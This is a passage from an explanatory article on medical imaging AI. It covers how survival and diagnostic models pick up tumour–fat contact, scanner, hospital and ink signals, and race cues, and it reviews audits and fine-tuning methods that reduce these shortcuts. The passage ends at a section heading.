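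The team then regressed the score on the same records: age, sex, grade, T category, N category, whether tumour remained at the cut edge, and whether it had entered lymph vessels or veins. **These explained 18% of the variance in both sets.**

To describe the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues grouped tumour tissue by appearance. An image-similarity network trained on everyday photographs converted 100,000 tumour patches into lists of numbers, and an algorithm divided these into 200 clusters. The team could then describe each patient by the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster. They also selected ten clusters that together predicted the score well.

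| What the regression used | R² in set 1 | R² in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details and pathologist's findings | 18% | 18% |
| Ten image clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 image clusters | 73% | 80% |

These values are adjusted, so the number of clusters alone does not account for the increase. Between 20% and 27% of the variance was still unexplained.

The language of pathology can describe some of the remaining 82% of the score. The team could not test several signs that pathologists know, including tumour budding (single cells or tiny groups that break away from the tumour) and the number of immune cells in the tumour. Pathologists also described the ten clusters in ordinary terms. For instance, the cluster with the most negative weight showed low-grade tumour that still formed tubules. A pathology report gives one grade for the whole tumour, whereas the clusters record how much of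 the tumour has each appearance. Part of the gap between 18% and about 60% therefore exists because pathologists don't write down everything they have words for.

The 18% may also include terms that the model doesn't use. The N category was among the terms most closely associated with the score, but pathologists determine it from lymph nodes, and the team had excluded slides of lymph nodes. The model must have responded to something else that tends to occur in patients whose cancer has spread, just as it responded to the ink rather than the pigment network in the earlier example.

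Pathologists described one of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour with tubules. Its patches received some of the lowest risk scores, and in set 1, patients with a larger share of them had clearly lower scores. In set 2 the association could have been due to chance. The model may have responded to the low-grade tissue under the blur or to the blur itself. Blurring sharp patches of the same tissue and scoring them again would separate the two effects. Either way, the cluster raises R², so an appearance that comes partly from the scanner's focus counts as "explained".

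### The tumour-adipose feature

The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells, which have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue, next to a large amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour-adipose feature (TAF).

Patches in the cluster with fat had an average risk score of 2.76, and no other cluster exceeded 0.97. For comparison, pathologists marked known warning signs on 161 slides. Patches with tumour inside lymph or blood vessels averaged 1.03, patches with tumour around nerves 0.75, and patches with budding no more than 0.33. Because these scores are for single patches, they are more direct evidence of what the model responds to than a regression across patients, although the patches with fat also contained more abnormal tumour cells than many others.

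The amount of the feature also predicted survival without the model. The percentage of such patches had an AUC of 0.682 in set 2, almost the same as the model's 0.686, and 0.661 in set 1.

The feature predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were all category T3. This suggests that the model had not simply rediscovered the T category, although a tumour that has grown through the bowel wall does reach the fat outside it. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as fat cells that help the tumour grow or a tumour edge that spreads irregularly, but leave the question open.

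They then tested whether people could learn to see the feature. Two pathologists and three colleagues from other fields, all members of the research team, studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which came from the cluster. The pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three on 90.0% to 95.5%. Because the answers were scored against the algorithm's own grouping, the test shows that people can recognise the cluster but doesn't establish that it is a single biological phenomenon.

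In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues reported a harder test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, looked for the feature in 258 consecutive colon cancers, using glass slides and ordinary microscopes. They found it in 120 cases and graded it as unifocal, multifocal or widespread. Before discussing their differences, they agreed in 90% of cases on whether it was widespread, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that discounts chance) of 0.69. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for detecting tumour in vessels on the standard stain, a finding pathologists have reported for years.

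At any given time, patients with widespread TAF had an 87% higher risk of dying from any cause than patients of the same stage without it (hazard ratio 1.87). Smaller amounts made no visible difference. The main analysis, planned in advance, combined multifocal and widespread cases. These patients had a higher risk of death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55), but the result for death from the cancer (1.86) could have been due to chance, since only 36 patients had died of it.

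### The same sign, found at the microscope

In the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues, pathologists in Augsburg described a very similar sign that they had found by eye and called SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas). Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024) review the work on it in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*. A colorectal tumour is SARIFA-positive if, somewhere at its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells. Usually the body forms a band of scar-like or inflamed tissue between the two. In an early study, checking a slide took 22 seconds on average.

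Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, who included members of both teams, compared TAF with SARIFA in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). Of 175 published TAF patches, 117 (67%) met the definition of SARIFA. All 25 of the patches most typical of the cluster met it, and none of the 125 control patches did.

A pathologist's definition excludes the other third of the TAF patches, but the clustering algorithm included them because it grouped patches by overall resemblance. In many, a strip of tissue or inflammation lay between tumour and fat. In some, only mucus touched the fat. A few had no tumour cells next to the fat, but inflammation or small clusters of nerve cells that look similar.

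Survival may depend on whether the tumour directly touches fat. Among 138 SARIFA-negative cancers from a public collection, 45 had tumour close to fat but not touching it. These patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the other 93, though the groups were small and their overall survival tended to be shorter. Reitsam and colleagues also found that two genes involved in the uptake and transport of fat, *CD36* and *FABP4*, were more active in tumours with TAF. This fits the idea that the tumour feeds on the fat cells. However, the measurements came from whole tissue samples, and a sample with more fat cells would probably show more activity of such genes whatever the tumour cells were doing.

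The evidence on survival is stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, July 2026) combined published results that were already adjusted for other risk factors. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from their cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Across five groups totalling 4,545 patients, the ratio for death from any cause was 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68). The results varied little between groups.

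All the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Two of the meta-analysis's four authors come from the group that introduced SARIFA. SARIFA is also rare in early tumours, few of which have reached the fat outside the bowel. The figures apply to direct contact between tumour and fat, so they support the tumour-adipose feature only as far as the two overlap.

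Once doctors name a sign and record it, its contribution to a model's score counts as explained. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined a different model that also predicts survival from slides with the standard stain (H&E). In 349 patients, SARIFA, T category and lymph node status together explained 29.6% of the variance in the model's score, leaving about 70% unexplained by these terms. SARIFA had by far the largest effect, and T category had no clear effect. If SARIFA had not been included, its separate contribution would have counted as unexplained, although the model would have worked the same way.

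### A remainder that came from the scanning

In an example of the opposite kind, Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) trained a model on slides from the same Graz archive to predict whether a colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes (*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*). Technicians had scanned most of the stage II cases, which by definition have no such spread, before the stage III cases.

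During development, the team noticed that the model gave higher probabilities of spread to slides scanned after a certain date, even among patients without any spread. They checked the scanning notes, file metadata and slides but never found out what had changed. Grade, T category and the other clinical terms did not differ between the earlier and later cases. The team finally dropped all development cases from before that date.

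In a regression on clinical terms, this scanning trace and the contact between tumour and fat would look alike, because both predict the score and neither is in the pathologist's report. An R² of 18% leaves 82% of the variance in the score unexplained, whether that part reflects a sign of aggressive cancer or a change in the scanning room. A smaller remainder would be no safer if it came from the scanning. Evidence from outside the regression distinguished the two. People could see the tumour-adipose feature, it predicted survival in Italian patients, and pathologists elsewhere had found nearly the same thing without a model. People who looked for the scanning trace could not see it, and it predicted spread only because of the order in which one archive had scanned its cases.

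The two can also occur in the same model. The survival model of Wulczyn and colleagues learned from the same archive, and since stage III patients die of their cancer more often, a trace of the scan date could have helped it too. This is one possible reason why the score was associated with N category even though the model's input included no lymph nodes. It cannot account for the whole result, because the score also separated patients within each stage. Krogue and colleagues later selected five image clusters that improved the prediction of spread, one of which showed mostly fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells.

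## Scanner, hospital and marking signals in model predictions

Hospitals, scanners and pen marks can predict a diagnosis in much the same way as the scan date did in the Graz archive. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how many of their patients have a given disease, so a model can use differences in equipment to help predict the diagnosis without detecting any sign of the disease.

### How a hospital comes to predict a disease

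Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, a referral centre, 400 of the patients have the disease, compared with 100 at hospital B. The hospitals also use different exposure settings, so A's images are slightly darker. Such differences in exposure may be one reason models can predict a patient's race.

A model could ignore the lungs and give every darker image a high score. Of the 500 ill patients, 80% come from hospital A, and of the 1,500 healthy patients, 40% do. If someone picks one ill and one healthy patient at random, the ill one comes from A and the healthy one from B in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases. Both come from the same hospital in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of cases, and these ties count half:

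AUC = 0.48 + 0.44 / 2 = 0.70

Within either hospital, the same model has an AUC of 0.50.

A trained model would usually combine the image's darkness with the lung findings. The odds of disease are 400 to 600 at hospital A and 100 to 900 at B, six times higher at A, so training tends to add ln 6 = 1.79 to the logit of every darker image. If the lungs give no evidence either way, the model predicts a 0.40 probability of disease for a patient at A and 0.10 for a patient at B. Both figures are correct as long as nothing changes. But if B buys the same machine as A, the predicted probability for its patient rises from 0.10 to 0.40 even though the lungs are the same. An explanation that lists only lung findings would not show this change.

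### Four early cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found this pattern in 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

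The network's drop in performance on images from Indiana raised the suspicion that it was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, and two further experiments supported this. In the first, a separate network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of the images. In the second, the team varied the share of pneumonia cases from each training hospital. When the rates differed tenfold, the network did better on images from the two training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A list of lung findings could not have shown the cause, because it would not include the hospital.

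In some early COVID-19 datasets, the positive and negative images came from entirely separate sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks trained on positive images from one public collection and negative images from another. One network had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from those collections and about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the networks relied on, among other things, the lettering at the edge of the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders, neither of which would appear on a list of signs of COVID-19.

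Chest drains are a different kind of shortcut because they come from treatment, not equipment. Doctors insert a drain to remove the air of a pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues report that about 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one public test set already had one. A network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Discovering this required a radiologist to look through the images and record the drains. A list of diseases would have missed them, but many radiology lists also include "support devices", a concept that could have revealed the problem.

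The skin-marking study by Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) has the simplest design. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after drawing on the surrounding skin with a surgical pen, and gave both versions to Moleanalyzer pro, the commercial system mentioned earlier. Specificity, the share of harmless moles that the system recognised as harmless, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Among the 107 harmless moles, false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the team cropped out the ink, specificity rose to 97.2%. Since the lesions were the same, the ink must have changed the result. None of the seven checklist criteria covers ink, although anyone can see it and a developer could easily add it to the concept set.

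Ink, drains and lettering all have ordinary names, and people found them by looking. That is much harder with a slight difference in stain.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

A pathology foundation model turns each small patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers, often more than a thousand. Other developers then train small models on these embeddings to recognise particular diseases. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and if the embeddings encode these differences, every model trained on them receives that information too.

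De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres, covering five cancer types. A simple classifier identified the cancer type from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, with 83.0% accuracy, and the medical centre with 99.3%. For UNI2-h, a later model from another group, the accuracies were 75.4% and 96.0%.

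They also examined which patches lie close together. For each patch they took the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and computed a robustness index:

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts cover all patches. An index above 1 means that similarity reflects biology more than the centre. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and Virchow2 scored 1.2.

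This grouping can produce wrong diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the majority label among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for each error. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre. A neighbour-based classifier is especially vulnerable because it uses the whole embedding and cannot learn to ignore the numbers that encode the centre.

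PathoROB, a public benchmark that several of the same researchers helped to build, uses a revised index. Its formula, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives it, is:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. The index leaves out neighbours that share both class and centre, or neither, because they don't show which of the two made the patches similar. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 20 share both the class and the centre, 18 share only the class, 6 share only the centre and 6 share neither. The older index is (20 + 18) / (20 + 6) = 1.46, and the PathoROB index is 18 / (18 + 6) = 0.75. On the PathoROB scale, 0.5 means that biology and centre have equal influence, and 1 means that the centre has no influence.

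The benchmark covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics. The developers could identify which hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the embeddings of 20 foundation models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' robustness indices ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

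The average can hide very poor results on particular tissue. In *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), scores on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients (the Camelyon data) range from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for the team's own model. A score of 0.019 means that, among neighbours that shared either the hospital or the cancer status but not both, 98% shared the hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five Dutch hospitals in these data used the same scanner model, and that their patches formed a single cloud in the Phikon-v2 embeddings, while the two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own. Much of the "hospital" signature may therefore come from the scanner.

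Training on more slides seems to help, but other factors matter too. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. HERO, which Li and colleagues at Caris Life Sciences trained on about 575,000 slides, scored 0.892 on average, while Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million, scored 0.861. Li and colleagues limited how often common kinds of tissue appeared in HERO's training, though their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this. Model rankings appear fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 models with another measure, and their rankings on three benchmarks correlated at about 0.90.

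### When an encoded signal changes a diagnosis

Being able to read the hospital from an embedding does not show that a diagnostic model uses that information, as with the concept activation vectors described earlier. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) makes this point for brain MRI, where the site can be recovered from the output of an untrained network. The paper also notes that "site" includes the people each centre recruited. A site classifier may therefore succeed partly by recognising an older or sicker group of patients.

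The clearest experiment on the difference comes from photoacoustic imaging, in which short laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound. The primary paper is *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026). The work reached a wider audience in October 2026 through a blog post, *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), which reported that networks identified the individual device with 100% accuracy and used its signature to diagnose disease. The post gives the finding correctly but makes the evidence seem broader than it is. The study used four devices from the same product line, but the images of people came from only two, both in Erlangen, which were different versions of the product. The team examined the other two in a water tank.

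Bender and colleagues used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. They first corrected the images for known faults such as broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. A network could still tell perfectly which of two devices had taken an image (AUC 1.0). Given only a 3 by 3 millimetre square at a single wavelength, it reached an AUC of 0.74.

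They then trained networks to diagnose the disease and varied how strongly device and disease were correlated in the training data. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, φ. If both devices supply the same number of images and half of the people are ill, φ is the difference between the rates of illness for the two devices. A φ of 0.5 then means that 75% of the people imaged with one device are ill, and 25% of those imaged with the other.

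When device and illness were unlinked in training (φ = 0), the networks diagnosed patients about equally well on both devices. When φ had an absolute value of 0.5, they did well only on test data with the same link or a stronger one, and their accuracy fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. They tended to call people ill on one device and healthy on the other. This bias was already visible at 0.25, which is below the 0.35 of the two-hospital example. At 1, where every ill person in the training data had been on the same device, the networks based their diagnoses entirely on the device. Bender and colleagues included this setting as an extreme case. It matches Yesil's example, in which one hospital scans only healthy people and another only patients.

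The networks could recognise the device throughout, but it distorted the diagnosis only when the training data linked it to the disease. Even in the unbiased networks, the early layers contained plenty of information about the device. The disease was hard to recognise (AUC about 0.77) and the device was easy, which makes a network more likely to use the device as a shortcut than it would be if the disease were obvious. Heatmaps worked fairly well here. As the link between device and disease grew stronger, their focus moved from the middle of the calf towards noise above the skin, which no one could mistake for a diseased artery. This noise has a fixed place in the image, unlike a change in stain or exposure.

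Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar experiment on pathology slides. They tested six foundation models on four tasks, such as distinguishing two types of lung cancer, each with slides from two centres. They kept the number of training slides constant while increasing the link between centre and diagnosis from 0 to 1, on a scale equivalent to the size of φ. The test slides had no such link. Across models and tasks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses) fell as the link in the training slides grew stronger. This shows that the centre signal can influence the diagnosis of a whole slide.

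The models whose embeddings recorded the centre most strongly did not always do worst. Carretero and colleagues summarise each model by its average balanced accuracy over the whole range of links, where 50% is guessing. KEEP's embeddings were among the two least dominated by the centre, and KAIKO's were the most dominated. With one common way of combining patches, KEEP averaged 85.7% on breast cancer types and KAIKO 61.7%, as expected. On lymph nodes, however, KEEP averaged 54.8% and KAIKO 61.6%. The average reflects both susceptibility to the shortcut and general skill at the task, so KEEP may simply have been poor at finding these metastases. The way patches are combined also affects the average. Embeddings from another model, CONCH, gave 79.1% on lymph nodes with one method and 66.2% with another.

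Researchers can also alter the signal in a trained model's input, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) simulates different staining conditions on the same slides and applies 306 classifiers for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour. Depending on the classifier, the AUC varied by 0.007 to 0.079 between conditions. A small change in AUC is not fully reassuring, because if a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same but more patients would cross the threshold for treatment. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a study that compared identical slides on different scanners and found roughly this kind of shift.

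A simple control can guard against mistaking signs of the hospital for signs of disease. In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise diseases of the brain and spinal cord from tissue that pathologists usually regard as non-diagnostic. They compared the models with a baseline that used only each slide's origin, much as Zech and colleagues had ranked X-rays by hospital. Some disease signal remained after they removed the influence of where the slides came from. Without that control, differences between laboratories could have explained the entire result.

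### Correcting for stain and scanner

One remedy is to make images or embeddings from different hospitals look alike. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of a slide to a common standard. ComBat, a statistical method from genetics, removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of each embedding dimension. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to 48 combinations of foundation model, task and method of combining patches. It lowered the score in 34 and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. In the worst case, the KEEP model's score on breast cancer types fell from 85.7% to 77.2%. This is probably because, when most cancers of one type come from one hospital, removing the differences between hospitals also removes some of the differences between cancer types.

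*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that combining stain normalisation with embedding correction did not eliminate the performance drops on PathoROB either. BIFOLD says that such methods can substantially reduce the risk of errors caused by hospital signals. In an example it gives of such an error, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

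Fine-tuning changes the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* introduces a method called SPECTRA, which uses a public collection of the same tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and the same 900 places in the tissue under both.
2. Take one patch from the first combination and compare its embedding with those of all 900 patches from the second.
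3. Adjust the model so that the patch from the same place becomes the most similar and the other 899 become less similar.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot use these to find the right one and has to rely on the tissue. The team trained only small added components, totalling less than 5% of the original model's size.

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten models with a method they have not described in detail. Five models appear in both studies, and their average PathoROB indices are very similar:

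| Foundation model | Before | After SPECTRA | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The models lost little of their ability to recognise tissue. With SPECTRA, accuracy in classifying patches by their neighbours changed by between −0.005 and +0.003. Average performance on a set of slide-level tasks rose for all ten of Filiot and colleagues' models, from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

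The change was most visible in Phikon-v2. Before fine-tuning, clustering the lymph-node patches by their embeddings partly separated them by hospital (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but not by the presence of cancer (0.00). After fine-tuning, agreement was 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer. None of these hospitals had contributed images to the fine-tuning. Phikon, an older related model, improved much less on the same tissue. Its PathoROB index rose from 0.011 to 0.244, so the hospital signal still dominated.

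An index of 0.9 should not be taken as proof of safety. The SPECTRA team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which favours a high score on that benchmark. A separate test gives more convincing evidence. On combinations that included a stain or scanner kept out of training, the fine-tuned models found the matching patch among 256 in over 99% of cases across scanners and in 88% to 93% across stains. But the training tissue came from a single set of samples, so the models could not learn to ignore differences in how surgeons remove tissue or laboratories preserve it. Most importantly, the index measures which patches lie close together, not how far a diagnosis would still depend on the hospital. The experiment by Carretero and colleagues tests that dependence, but its six models included none of these fine-tuned versions.

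### Auditing a dataset before training

A recognisable signal does harm when the training data link it to the disease, so developers can look for such links before training a model. In the summer of 2026, ICT&health (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post (*New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*) reported on G-AUDIT, a tool for this purpose from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*.

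G-AUDIT gives two numbers to each recorded attribute *A*, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. With *Y* for the diagnosis and *Â* for a network's guess of the attribute from the image alone:

utility = *I*(*A*; *Y*)

detectability = *I*(*A*; *Â*)

*I* is the mutual information introduced earlier, adjusted for chance and scaled. Utility is high if the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis, and detectability is high if the image reveals the attribute. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. Where the disease affects the image, a network might guess the attribute by first recognising the disease, so the team trains separate networks for each diagnosis.

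Drenkow and colleagues applied this to a public collection of 25,331 skin images that many melanoma models learn from:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

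The network could still detect the original height of an image after the team had resized and cropped all images to the same format, probably because height correlates with the camera or clinic. Original height is a non-medical feature that no clinical vocabulary contains and no dermatologist could check.

Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. In the two-hospital example, knowing the hospital removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, yet it was enough for an AUC of 0.70. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, gave it the same utility as the real attributes, and then reversed its link with the disease in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark is always visible and the link reverses completely, so it shows what a model could do with such a dataset rather than what any particular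 model does.

The news reports blur this distinction. The Jerusalem Post illustrates the tool with a model that produced "40% more false positives" on marked skin. That figure matches the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, not a G-AUDIT result. The increase was in percentage points, and the number of false positives more than tripled. The newspaper's other example is a model that associates rulers with cancer because a specialist cancer clinic uses them more often. This shortcut is plausible, but the skin audit did not test for rulers or ink because neither was among the recorded attributes.

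Drenkow and colleagues point out that researchers found the chest drains and lettering on X-rays by manual inspection, and argue that their tool would have detected them automatically. The tool could have done so only if someone had already recorded which images contained a drain or lettering. Like a concept set, an audit of attributes is limited to what someone has recorded, but its list can include the scanner, clinic and date, which hospitals often store with the image.

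## Race and other demographic signals in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. Hospitals often record a patient's race, but nobody has fully worked out which features of an X-ray reveal it. The team treats race as a social, political and legal category, and notes that people differ more genetically within races than between them.

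### How well networks predict race

The largest experiments used chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two. A network that relied on a quirk of one hospital, like the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, should have done much worse elsewhere.

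Other kinds of images gave similar results. A network trained on chest CT scans from a lung-screening trial had an AUC of 0.96 on scans from that trial, and 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. The AUC was 0.92 for neck X-rays, 0.91 for hand X-rays (0.87 in another of the paper's tables) and 0.81 for mammograms. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the result was lower because that study adapted networks first trained on other collections.

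### Named candidates and filtered images

Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether known differences between groups could explain the result. They gave simple models only the candidate information, without the image, and measured how well these predicted race:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
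| Disease labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The team also tried to remove possible cues to race from the images. Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96. On X-rays without any recorded disease, the AUC was 0.94. It fell further, to 0.75, when the team trained a network on images with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing a dataset usually means training on fewer images, which may explain part of the drop.

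These tests rule out single, simple explanations better than they rule out combinations. Body-mass index, for instance, doesn't capture where a person carries fat and muscle, which an X-ray also shows. The team accepts that many small differences together could be partly responsible.

Next they degraded the images with low-pass filters, which keep broad shapes and shading, and high-pass filters, which keep fine edges and texture. The networks lost accuracy only when low-pass filtering badly blurred the images. After high-pass filtering, the networks still predicted race from images that the team's radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.

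The signal is also spread across the image. The researchers divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares, and removing any one square made little difference. Most squares on their own gave almost the same accuracy as the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps marked as important, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher.

Race is the clearest case of a signal that no concept set can describe. A developer could add "race" to a list of concepts and train a model to score it. But a radiologist could not check that score against the image, as they could with surgical ink, because nobody can point to what "race" refers to in the image. A heatmap would not help either, because the signal is spread over the whole image.

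### What later work explains

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the grey levels instead of the anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discards every shape. These counts still predicted race. This fits the results from filtering and single squares but does not explain why the grey levels differ, since body composition, exposure settings and image processing can all change them.

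Lotter (2024) studied parameters of how X-rays are taken, such as the view, which depends on whether the beam enters through the patient's chest or back. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that Lotter found these parameters contribute substantially to the prediction of race. For example, if one racial group more often has X-rays taken in bed, the view carries information about race even without any difference in anatomy. Lotter also reduced a gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

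Differences in how images are acquired do not seem to fully explain why models can predict race. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict it after restricting training to images from one hospital location or one type of equipment, although neither restriction holds the view or the exposure constant.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to weaken the signal by changing the images before training. They trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and measured how well a new final layer could predict race from their activations. These AUCs are much lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues because the networks had learned to recognise diseases, not race. On X-rays from Stanford, the results were:

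| Preparation of the images | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average gap in diagnostic AUC between race groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping removed some of the information about race with almost no loss of accuracy, which Sutariya and Petersen consider promising. On new images from Boston, however, none of the methods made a clear difference to how well race could be predicted. The last column also suggests that removing information about race and narrowing the diagnostic gap are separate problems. Masking removed the most information about race but did not change the gap, while the gap was slightly smaller with the contrast adjustment, which removed none.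 The differences in the gap are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the signal in words. They trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the images that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. A language model proposed differences between small samples of the two groups, and another model scored each proposal on all the selected images. By these scores, the White group had more implanted ports for drugs, breathing tubes at a typical height and large hernias. For the Asian group, seven of the ten highest-ranked differences described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

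The evidence from Shen and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race. Their method describes differences between two sets of images without testing which differences the network responds to, and the tip of a catheter cannot explain why most single squares of an X-ray are enough to predict race. The method also proposes differences as phrases in the style of radiology reports, so it is unlikely to propose a slight shift in grey levels. On a benchmark with known answers, its first proposal was correct 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest cases.

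### Who gets a wrong all-clear

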